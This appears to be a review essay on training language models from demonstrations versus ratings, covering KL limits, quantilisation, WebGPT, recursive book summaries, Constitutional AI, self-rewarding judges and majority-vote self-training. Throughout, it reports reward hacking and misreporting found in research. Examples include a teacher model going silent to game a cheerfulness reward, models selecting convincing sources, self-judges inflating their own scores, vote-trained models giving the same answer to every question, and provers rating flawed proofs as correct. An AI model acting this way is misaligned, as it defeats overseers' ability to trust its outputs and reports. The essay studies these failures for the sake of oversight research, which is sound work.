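The most direct remedy is to collect new ratings as the system changes, so that the rating model learns about the odd answers the system has begun to give. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If developers cover a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new rating model for each, every round gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). The total is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

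which is βd ln k more than a single round would give. At the distance where a single rating model would have reached its peak, three rounds slightly more than double the gain. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the formula holds for short distances, which it can't do indefinitely.

Fresh ratings don't reduce the random error behind α. They also don't correct the raters' own mistakes, so asking more ChatGPT users to rate answers wouldn't have stopped the flattery.

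### Staying close to an imitator

Christiano named the KL penalty as one way to stop training from exploiting the overseer. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, because true quality at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

Cohen and colleagues also proved a theorem about how little such a limit may constrain the system. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable theory of how a trusted person behaves and favours simple ones. According to one of these theories, the person acts normally until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. This theory fits past behaviour as well as the theory that the person always acts normally. If describing the event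 and the reward takes 20 extra bits, it keeps about a millionth of the normal theory's weight. A system trained for reward can wait for the event and then follow this theory indefinitely, with a single increase of about 14 nats in its KL divergence from the imitator.

More data about the person barely helps, because the system only has to wait for a slightly more complicated event. The KL required also doesn't grow with time, so the limit that matters is the total KL allowed over the system's life. Even a strict-sounding limit of 1 per answer allows a total of 1,000 over 1,000 answers.

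To test this in practice, Cohen and colleagues had a language model play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded cheerful. They capped the KL for each conversation at 10 or 20. With a cap of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward every time. The first few silences used most of the KL, and later ones added almost none. Another language model rated the untrained teacher better 89 percent of the time. With a cap of 10, the teacher also moved toward silence, but with less success.

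A KL of 10 corresponds to behaviour the imitator would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly respond to a student with silence even that often, so the imitator probably gave silence too much weight. The experiment supports the idea that a trained system can adopt simple behaviour to which an imitator still assigns some probability. It doesn't test whether the most dangerous strategies are simple, and the theorem concerns a learner that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both points, but reply that more careful and open-minded learners may come closer to that ideal learner and so share its weakness.

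One proposed remedy is an imitator that keeps several plausible theories of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three theories put answer C at 1 percent, 0.1 percent and zero, the imitator puts it at zero, and a system with any finite limit on its KL divergence from the imitator can then never choose C. When the theories disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system uses the remainder to ask a person for help. As long as the imitator keeps a correct theory, staying close to it is at least as strict as staying close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a large model, so the method has had no practical test. It would also keep a system from useful actions that no person would take.

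### Sampling from the top fraction

Dai suggested quantilisation, which means sampling from the best-rated fraction q of the reference system's answers. *Recursive Quantilizers II* states that if the reference system causes a catastrophe with probability c, the quantilised system does so with probability at most c/q. If c is one in a million and q is 1 percent, the risk is at most one in 10,000. This bound holds however badly the judge errs.

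A KL limit gives weaker protection because it restricts only an average, so a system can use most of the allowance to make one answer more likely. In the three-answer example, sampling from the top 30 percent gives the wrong answer C 17 percent of the time and an average quality of 7.0. Maximising the average rating at the same KL, 1.2, gives C 46 percent of the time and an average quality of only 5.1. The quantilised system's average predicted rating is less than 0.2 points lower, but its average true quality is almost 2 points higher.

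The guarantee weakens if each round of training starts from the previous round's system, as in iterated amplification. Quantilising the example a second time raises C from 17 to 56 percent, and a third time raises it to 100 percent. Keeping the original reference system throughout would prevent this, but would also limit how far the system can improve. *Recursive Quantilizers II* describes a possible solution in which each round also makes the judge better at recognising catastrophes, so that the added risk shrinks fast enough to keep the total small. The essay gives no argument that the judge would improve that quickly.

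## Experiments that compare copying with rating

Several research teams have trained the same language model both ways, on demonstrations and on ratings, and compared the results. In two early experiments, both from OpenAI in 2021, people supplied the ratings. Much of the work since 2025 uses a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Answers that merely look good rarely pass such a check, so a method that does well with a checker may do worse with human raters.

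### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model typed commands to search, follow links and quote passages, then wrote an answer that cited its quotations. GPT-3 didn't know the commands, so training had to start with demonstrations. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of the model's answers.

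The researchers first trained an imitation model on the demonstrations, then used a rating model to improve on it. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation model to a single answer from it 68 percent of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, to the imitation model's answers 58 percent of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone. The researchers suggest that 64 attempts let the system visit many more web pages before choosing an answer. They also suspect that reinforcement learning exploited the rating model's errors more, since the rating model had learned mostly from answers produced by imitation or best-of selection.

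Raters also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' own answers 56 percent of the time. A perfect copy of the demonstrators would score 50 percent. Nakano and colleagues noted that an imitator might do slightly better by leaving out people's occasional mistakes, but they took the result as a sign that ratings were essential.

The gap between reinforcement learning and imitation had at first looked much larger, but most of it disappeared when the researchers tuned the imitation model's number of passes through the demonstrations and the amount of randomness in its answers. Comparing against a poorly tuned imitation model can therefore make training on ratings look better than it is.

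Each demonstration took about 15 minutes to write, and each comparison took about 10 because raters had to check the claims in both answers against the quoted sources. In total, the demonstrations took roughly 1,550 hours and the comparisons 3,600, although the researchers kept about a quarter of the comparisons for evaluation. Even if the extra hours had been spent on demonstrations, the imitation model probably would not have matched best-of-64. The researchers estimated that doubling the number of demonstrations produced a model that won about 53 percent of comparisons with the earlier version. At that rate, matching best-of-64 would take nearly six doublings, or more than 50 times as many demonstrations.

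Nakano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false statement. *Imitative falsehoods* are ones that the training objective encourages, such as common misconceptions in the text a model copies, and they would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. *Non-imitative falsehoods* occur when the model fails to achieve its objective, such as when it invents a plausible detail, so better training should reduce them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself. WebGPT still repeated some misconceptions. It answered another question by quoting an unreliable page that claimed the power of thought can make wishes come true.

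Ratings can encourage falsehoods of their own. WebGPT's raters judged whether the quoted sources supported a claim, without doing independent research. A system can do well under that rule by choosing convincing sources and leaving out contrary evidence. Nakano and colleagues warned that more capable models would probably do this more. Even perfect training wouldn't remove these falsehoods, because the rating rule rewards them.

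### Summarising whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), the other 2021 project, is the nearest thing to a large test of amplification with ratings. Christiano and Leike managed the project. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People supplied demonstrations and comparisons at every level, but above the lowest level they read the model's summaries instead of the book. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarising it took another, over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

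Unlike in full iterated amplification, the program always divided the work in the same way, and nobody trained a model to summarise a whole book in one step.

The same people wrote demonstrations and made comparisons, so the researchers could measure how long each took. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took another 4, and choosing between two summaries took 1.5. The researchers asked for three comparisons per passage, which spread the reading time across all three. A comparison then took 1.8 minutes on average, while a demonstration took 6.5.

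They used a 6-billion-parameter model to test how much each kind of data helped with the lowest-level summaries. The hours in this table follow from the average times:

| Training data | Human time | Quality of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 hours | |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 690 hours | About the same as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 hours | |
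| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 hours | Clearly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit of information, while a written summary may carry thousands. Still, once the model had learned the basics from demonstrations, comparisons became more worthwhile to collect than further demonstrations. Comparisons were also much cheaper relative to demonstrations than they were in WebGPT, where raters had to check sources, so their cost advantage evidently depends on how hard the answers are to check.

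For the final test, people read 40 popular books published in 2020, which were not in GPT-3's training data, and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. The 175-billion-parameter model trained on ratings clearly beat an imitation model of the same size, though it was also trained on much more data. The gap was smaller for the 6-billion-parameter models. A little over 5 percent of the best large model's summaries scored 6, but its average score was far below that of human summaries.

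Training on the upper levels of the tree was disappointing. Models trained only on the opening section of each book, at the two lowest levels, summarised whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no firm explanation and couldn't rule out a bug or chance. But they found that raters agreed less when working from less coherent summaries, so moving up the tree too early gives a poorer training signal.

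Raters also judged each summary only against the text directly below it. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter to know this and wrote that he had proposed marriage. A rater one level up would see only that mistaken summary, and would have reason to approve a new summary that repeated the mistake. Wu and colleagues wanted raters and models to be able to consult the original text, but the models could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time. The disappointing result therefore comes from a weak form of amplification, in which the overseer couldn't ask a follow-up question.

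### Why a rating model helps

Training the answer system with a rating model usually works better than training it directly on people's comparisons. This can seem surprising, because the rating model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of using human comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Both used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. The first applied DPO directly to the human comparisons. The second used the same comparisons to train a rating model, had the answer system write 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-rated ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap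 stayed about the same when the researchers used less data.

They also proved that the two methods give the same result if training is perfect and the rating model and the answer system can represent the same set of scores. The advantage must therefore come from how real networks learn. They argue that a good judge is often simpler than a good writer, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then need only consider the answer systems that such a simple judge would rate best.

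If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. The researchers tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, and the advantage shrank to about 1 point. In another test, they replaced human preferences with a score for how many words a summary shared, in the same order, with one particular human-written summary, and the rating model gave no advantage. A judge has to know the human-written summary to give the right score, and a writer who knows it can copy it.

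These tests support the old argument that judging is easier than writing, but for networks instead of people. They also suggest that ratings should help least with yes-or-no questions. However, the experiments don't test ratings against demonstrations, because both methods learned from comparisons. Swamy and colleagues say a similar argument applies to demonstrations.

### Less varied answers

Models trained on predicted human ratings tend to repeat themselves. When Wu and colleagues started each round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's model, the model came to favour summaries that opened with "[X] reflects". They therefore started every round from the latest imitation model instead. Iterated amplification with ratings might need a similar precaution, since it runs many rounds.

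*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier results in which training on ratings improved the quality of answers but made them less varied. Averaging the KL penalty over the reference system's answers, instead of the trained system's, restored variety but lowered quality. The paper adds a reward for curiosity, which encourages the model to vary its choice of words, and reports more varied answers of about the same quality.

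When a system's answers become less varied, its uncertainty can also become harder to see. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, notes that a language model's probabilities are often well calibrated before training on human ratings, so that roughly 70 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. That training can make the probabilities less accurate by shifting probability towards answers that were already likely. An amplified overseer who asks ten copies of such a system the same question may get ten identical answers, and could easily mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

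*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which models trained by imitation gave more varied answers but did worse on unfamiliar inputs than models trained on human ratings.

### New rules and new subjects

Much of the recent work on unfamiliar tasks uses checkable answers. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks and then changed the rules, in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation). In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards using arithmetic. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

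The researchers started from a model with some imitation training, then spent equal computation on either more imitation or reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of card games solved, or of navigation steps taken correctly, under the new rules:

| Task | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | More imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
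| Navigation in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with pictures | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The imitator's losses are more striking than the gains from reinforcement learning. Its score fell from 80.8 to 1.3 percent, which suggests that it kept giving compass directions regardless of the instructions. During reinforcement learning, a program commented on every attempt and let the model try again, and the gains depended on this feedback. In the text card game, reinforcement learning added 6 points under the new rule when the model had ten checks per problem, but only half a point when it had one.

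Reinforcement learning also needed the initial imitation. Without it, the model's answers rambled so much that the program couldn't find an answer to reward. Too much imitation was also harmful, because the model lost its ability to handle new rules and reinforcement learning couldn't restore it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that imitation before reinforcement learning helps mainly when the original model is weak, and can do harm when it is strong.

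Later experiments suggest that the imitators in such comparisons often had too little training or unsuitable data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little in some other subjects and got worse at following instructions. With more passes, its scores in several other areas fell at first and then rose above their starting point. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 percent on a programming test and from 44.1 to 63.3 percent on a graduate-level science test. Training on lower-quality solutions reduced both scores. Smaller models gained less from the same data and seemed to copy the length of the reasoning more than its substance.

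The training that improved the model also made it more willing to produce harmful content, which it sometimes justified in its reasoning as being "for educational purposes". This happened even though the solutions it copied were all about mathematics. The effect was much smaller when Ren and colleagues removed the long reasoning. A model trained by imitation can evidently pick up a habit of arguing its way to an answer and then use it where nobody intended.

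Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined the effect of the amount of data. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems sampled eight answers per problem, while the imitator was at first trained on only one. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and the imitator scored lower. When the imitator was instead trained on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, it nearly matched reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 answers with wrong results, which may still contain useful steps, closed the remaining gap.

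Hou and colleagues think the extra answers help because they include rare ways of solving a problem. They identified 138 methods in the solutions and found that larger datasets included more of the uncommon ones. The trained model then used these uncommon methods on other subjects.

Some early failures of the models trained to imitate demonstrations may have had little to do with reasoning. One such model scored 1.1 percent on a multiple-choice test where random guessing would give about 10 percent, so it probably wasn't giving answers in the expected form.

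The best imitator in these experiments outperformed reinforcement learning, but 90 percent of its data came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning. The source of the data may explain why copying lagged in Chaudhry's experiment, where the copied answers came from the untrained model. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes that imitation can match or beat reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks, given suitable data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the data to narrow the gap for models that handle images.

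Few developers could apply Hou's remedy to human demonstrations. At 15 minutes per answer, as in WebGPT, writing 137,000 answers would take more than 34,000 hours. The remedy is more practical for imitative amplification, because a network can take the human's place, as in the 2018 experiments. The results apply less well to human ratings, because a checker rewards a correct answer under any rule, but a rating model can make new mistakes when the questions change.

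### What training erases

Learning a new task can make a model worse at old ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) measured this by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then testing it on unrelated tasks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare imitation and reinforcement learning at equal skill on the new task. Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, left the old abilities almost unchanged, while imitation damaged them, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

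How much a model forgot depended on how far training had moved it from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. This distance explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, and 71 percent in the language models. The training method affected forgetting only by changing this distance. A model trained to copy the reinforcement-learning model's answers forgot no more than that model did. In the digit experiment, the researchers also worked out which correct answers were closest to those the starting model tended to give, and a model trained to copy them forgot even less.

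The three-answer example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting system. Suppose a checker accepts the correct answers A and B, which start with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25, but rejects the wrong answer C. The nearest system that always passes drops C and gives A and B with probabilities of about 0.74 and 0.26. Its KL from the starting system is only 0.05. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at this nearest solution. Copying a demonstrator who always writes B also produces a system that always passes, but its KL is 1.4.

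The researchers then tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation because it trains on the model's own answers or because it makes bad answers less likely. They trained a model only on its own correct answers, drawing new ones as the model changed, and it forgot about as little as with ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that made bad answers less likely but took all its examples from elsewhere forgot about as much as imitation. The protection for old abilities therefore seems to come from sampling the current model frequently. Search then copy could have the same benefit if it refreshes its samples often enough.

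It is less clear that training on human ratings would protect them. A pass-or-fail reward treats all correct answers alike, so it stops pushing the model further once every answer passes. Graded ratings keep rewarding movement towards the highest-rated answer, however far away it is. In the example, that answer is C, at a KL of 3.0. WebGPT's largest model reached a KL of about 12 under reinforcement learning, even with a penalty and early stopping. Best-of-64 can't exceed a KL of 3.2, and raters preferred its answers to those from reinforcement learning.

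## Language models trained on their own ratings

In those comparisons, the ratings came from people, from models that predicted people's choices, or from programs that checked answers. Since 2022, researchers have also trained language models on ratings written by language models. In the most extreme version, one model writes answers, grades them and learns from its own grades, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the model being trained.

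### Ratings from a list of principles

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make a helpful model harmless without asking people to rate harm. Instead, they wrote two sets of 16 principles, one for each training stage.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts that people or another model had written to provoke harmful replies. The researchers then had it criticise and rewrite each answer four times, each time in light of a randomly chosen principle. They trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

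In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate language model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers combined 182,831 of these choices with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a rating model on both, and used it for reinforcement learning. The helpfulness ratings were therefore based on human judgments, while people influenced the harm ratings only through the principles and a few worked examples. The rating model stayed fixed while the answer system learned, so there was no feedback loop between them.

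Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human ratings of both qualities. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of machine ratings. The crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the people who supplied the older harm ratings had probably favored evasive answers, so the models trained on those ratings were judged by a different standard from the one used in their training.

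When the machine judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100 percent, and training on them produced more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by restricting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. With too much training, the answer system became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### Critiques for a human judge

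William Saunders, who had compared the two kinds of amplification in 2019, worked at OpenAI on a different use of machine feedback, in which people remained the judges and a model helped them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on human examples to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries.

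Judges who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than judges who worked alone. When a writer had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, judges found it 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. The writers considered 71 percent of the critiques made with help valid, close to the 73 percent for those made without. Judges also rated the model's own summaries lower when they had its critiques, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

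This is close to an amplified overseer, because the person consults a copy of the system whose work they are judging. But Saunders and colleagues didn't train the system on the better-informed ratings. They also found that when they used the model to choose between two summaries, its score for whether a summary had flaws worked better than the critiques it could write, and the gap was no smaller for larger models. As in the corroding cable example, the model seemed to contain information that didn't reach the judge. On two artificial tasks, addition and reading comprehension, the critiques worked better than the score.

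### One model as writer and judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, took the person out of the loop. They started with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the gradings, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Each round then went as follows:

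1. A separate, fixed model writes new questions.
2. The current model writes four answers to each question.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5 for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a pair.
5. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on these pairs.
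6. The new model becomes both writer and judge for the next round.

For example, if four answers about floating ice have average ratings of 4.3, 3.7, 3.3 and 1.7, the model learns to prefer the first to the last, and training does not use the middle two.

Yuan and colleagues measured how well the model answered by how often GPT-4 chose its answers over GPT-4 Turbo's. They measured how well it graded by how often it ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

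| Training so far | Win rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | | 65.1% |
| Human-written answers and example gradings | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| One round of self-grading | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Two rounds of self-grading | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The model got better at grading as well as answering, although the self-grading rounds added no new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is itself a form of instruction following, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better. Still, two rounds of self-grading raised the model's agreement with people by only 3 points, while training on the example gradings, which had been filtered using people's rankings, raised it by nearly 14.

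The improvement in the model's answers is also hard to interpret, because their average length more than doubled over the two rounds and judges tend to favour long answers. The researchers saw the same trend as GPT-4 when they compared answers to 50 questions blind, but length could have influenced them too. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, which suggests that it mainly learned to make better use of what it already knew.

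### Training the judge as well

If the writer improves faster than the judge, the grades soon stop being useful. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to prevent this by having a model judge its own gradings. The model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, wrote seven answers to each question and graded each answer 11 times. It then took the answer whose grades varied most, compared its gradings in pairs, and chose the more accurate one in each pair. Training favoured the better answers and the better gradings.

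Over four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent. Self-grading without the extra judging reached 35.5 percent. To keep answers from growing longer, the researchers used the shortest of the top-graded answers as the good example and the longest of the bottom-graded ones as the bad example.

The model's grading improved much less. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last through the later rounds. Its agreement with GPT-4's rankings of answer pairs was 56.0 percent at the start and 57.4 percent at the end.

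The model also came to favour higher scores. When two gradings gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second. Training on these choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. With nearly every answer close to full marks, the scores could barely distinguish better answers from worse ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they report that its growing biases hindered further progress in the third. People had supplied the examples for the judge's initial training, but nobody corrected its scores afterwards.

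### The gap that makes self-grading useful

A model can learn from its own grades only if they contain information that its answers don't already reflect. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the *generation-verification gap*:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here f is the writer, g is the judge, and J is the average true quality of the answers. The judge's score for an answer is û_g, and w turns that score into a weight. In the simplest case, answers that score above a threshold get a weight of 1 and the others get 0. The gap is then the average quality of the accepted answers minus the average quality of all answers. In self-grading, f and g are the same model.

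Suppose a model writes 100 answers to one question, and 40 are right. The gap depends on which answers it accepts:

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 64% | 24 points |
| 24 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 40% | 0 |
| 20 of 40 | 42 of 60 | 32% | −8 points |

In the top row, a model that perfectly copies its accepted answers goes from 40 to 64 percent right. In the middle row, it accepts three answers in five regardless of quality, so training on them doesn't improve its accuracy. In the bottom row, it accepts its wrong answers more often than its right ones, and training makes it worse. To improve, a model only has to accept its right answers more often than its wrong ones, though people often describe the condition as being better at judging than at writing. The gain shrinks as the model gets better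 at writing answers, because a model that is already right 99 percent of the time can gain at most 1 point.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of models. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap or a negative one, even when they could solve some of them. The gap, as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute, at least for some ways of asking for the grade.

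For trivia questions, the gap was below 1 point at every size, although the largest model answered 41 percent correctly. Someone who doesn't know a fact can't check it either, which is the same difficulty that Leike and colleagues saw with yes-or-no questions. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited, even though checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one. A model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8 percent of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised that to 25.8 percent. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family gained nothing, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

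When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts. They suspect that the models rejected rare correct answers, so training gradually removed them. The models also graded their own answers leniently, and on a scale from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

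A stronger judge widened the gap, and a stronger writer narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to detect. In other experiments, though, larger judges haven't always helped much. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned almost as much from its own judgments on open-ended questions as from those of models with up to 30 billion parameters. In the *Meta-Rewarding* experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate rose after one round of training on its own grades, but not after a round on grades from a 34-billion-parameter rating model. The researchers suspect the larger model favoured long answers.

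### When agreement replaces truth

A model can also rate its answers by how well they agree with one another. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They gave an answer a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 if it didn't, without telling the model which answers were right.

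On two of three training sets, the model did about as well on new problems as one trained with the correct answers, and at its best it roughly doubled its original accuracy. On the third set, which had 17,398 harder problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward the model gave itself rose sharply. By the end, the model was writing almost random text, followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

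The early gains occur because this reward drives the probability of the most common answer to 1, as *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves. A model that gives the right answer to a problem 60 percent of the time will end up always giving it, but a model that gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time will end up always giving that one. Voting therefore helps as long as the model's most common answer is right on most problems.

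The collapse can go further, with the model no longer giving its most common answer to each question but the same answer to every question. This also earns the full reward, because the reward depends only on agreement between the model's attempts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. All the attempts agreed, so each received a reward of 1.

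Shafayat and colleagues saw no such fall in accuracy when they trained on only 30 problems. They think the model quickly settled on an answer to each problem and then had nothing more to learn from the votes. With a large collection, the model keeps seeing new problems, and learning to give them all the same answer may be easier than learning to solve them. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) mentions a related explanation, that the problems share the network's parameters, so a change that increases agreement on one can affect the others.

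Training on small sets can still increase agreement without improving accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training on voted answers with training on true answers, using problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Agreement rose much faster under voting, but accuracy didn't rise with it.

Developers can also reward a model for confidence, for example when it assigns high probability to its own words. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested voting and several confidence rewards, and performance rose and then fell with all of them. When it fell depended mainly on how often the original model's confident answers were right, and much less on the training settings. The damage can differ between the two kinds of reward, however. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), confidence rewards concentrate the model's probability on a very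 small set of tokens. A model that collapsed under voting kept most of its reasoning and did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge tests.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse in three ways:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, which took 1 percent of the data.
- They took all the votes from the original model before training began, so the learner couldn't change its own targets. This was about as accurate as ordinary voting and much more stable.
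- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This matched training with correct answers on the whole collection, even when they chose the easy problems by how strongly the original votes agreed.

Only the first of these necessarily brings in outside information. *Co-RL* (2026) proposes training a varied group of models together, so that each gets a signal from models with different habits. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cautions that consensus does not independently guarantee correctness. It also describes a safeguard that intervenes when correct answers begin to disappear from the votes.

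These experiments don't directly show what happens when a model writes grades, as in Yuan's loop, because a written grade can depend on the content of an answer as well as its popularity. But written grades can also rise without better answers, as the *Meta-Rewarding* judge's did. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, with a language model grading the predictions. A model trained this way can learn to praise its own predictions, which raises the grades without making the predictions more accurate. The developers made part of the reward depend on fixed rules that check correctness, so praise can't influence that part.

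### Giving the judge more help than the writer

Training on self-written grades resembles approval-based amplification without the person. An amplified overseer has more time and help than the system had when it wrote the answer. In Yuan's loop, nobody is consulted once the rounds begin. The judge is the same model with a rubric and room for a justification of up to 100 words, and nothing in the design ensures that it judges answers better than it writes them. Averaging three or eleven grades removes some random error, but it doesn't correct a misconception that affects every grade.

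DeepSeek's system for mathematical proofs comes closer to amplification, because it gives the judge much more computation. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started from a weakness of earlier models, which often called a proof valid despite obvious errors. Their method trains three abilities:

- A *checker* reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the checker's reward fell with the distance between its score and theirs.
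- A second checker reviews the first one's list of flaws. Without it, the checker could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the reasons. Mathematicians rated examples of such lists to train it.
- A *prover* writes proofs and receives the checker's score as its reward.

The prover also has to assess its own work. When the researchers asked it to write and evaluate a proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the checker easily found flaws. They therefore based 76 percent of its reward on the proof and 24 percent on the self-assessment. A prover that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains why it fails can earn 0.24, but it earns nothing if it rates that proof perfect. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

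As the prover improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, so the checker needs new examples. Shao and colleagues had the checker analyse each new proof many times, and had the second checker review every analysis that reported a flaw. If the second checker confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. This procedure entirely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

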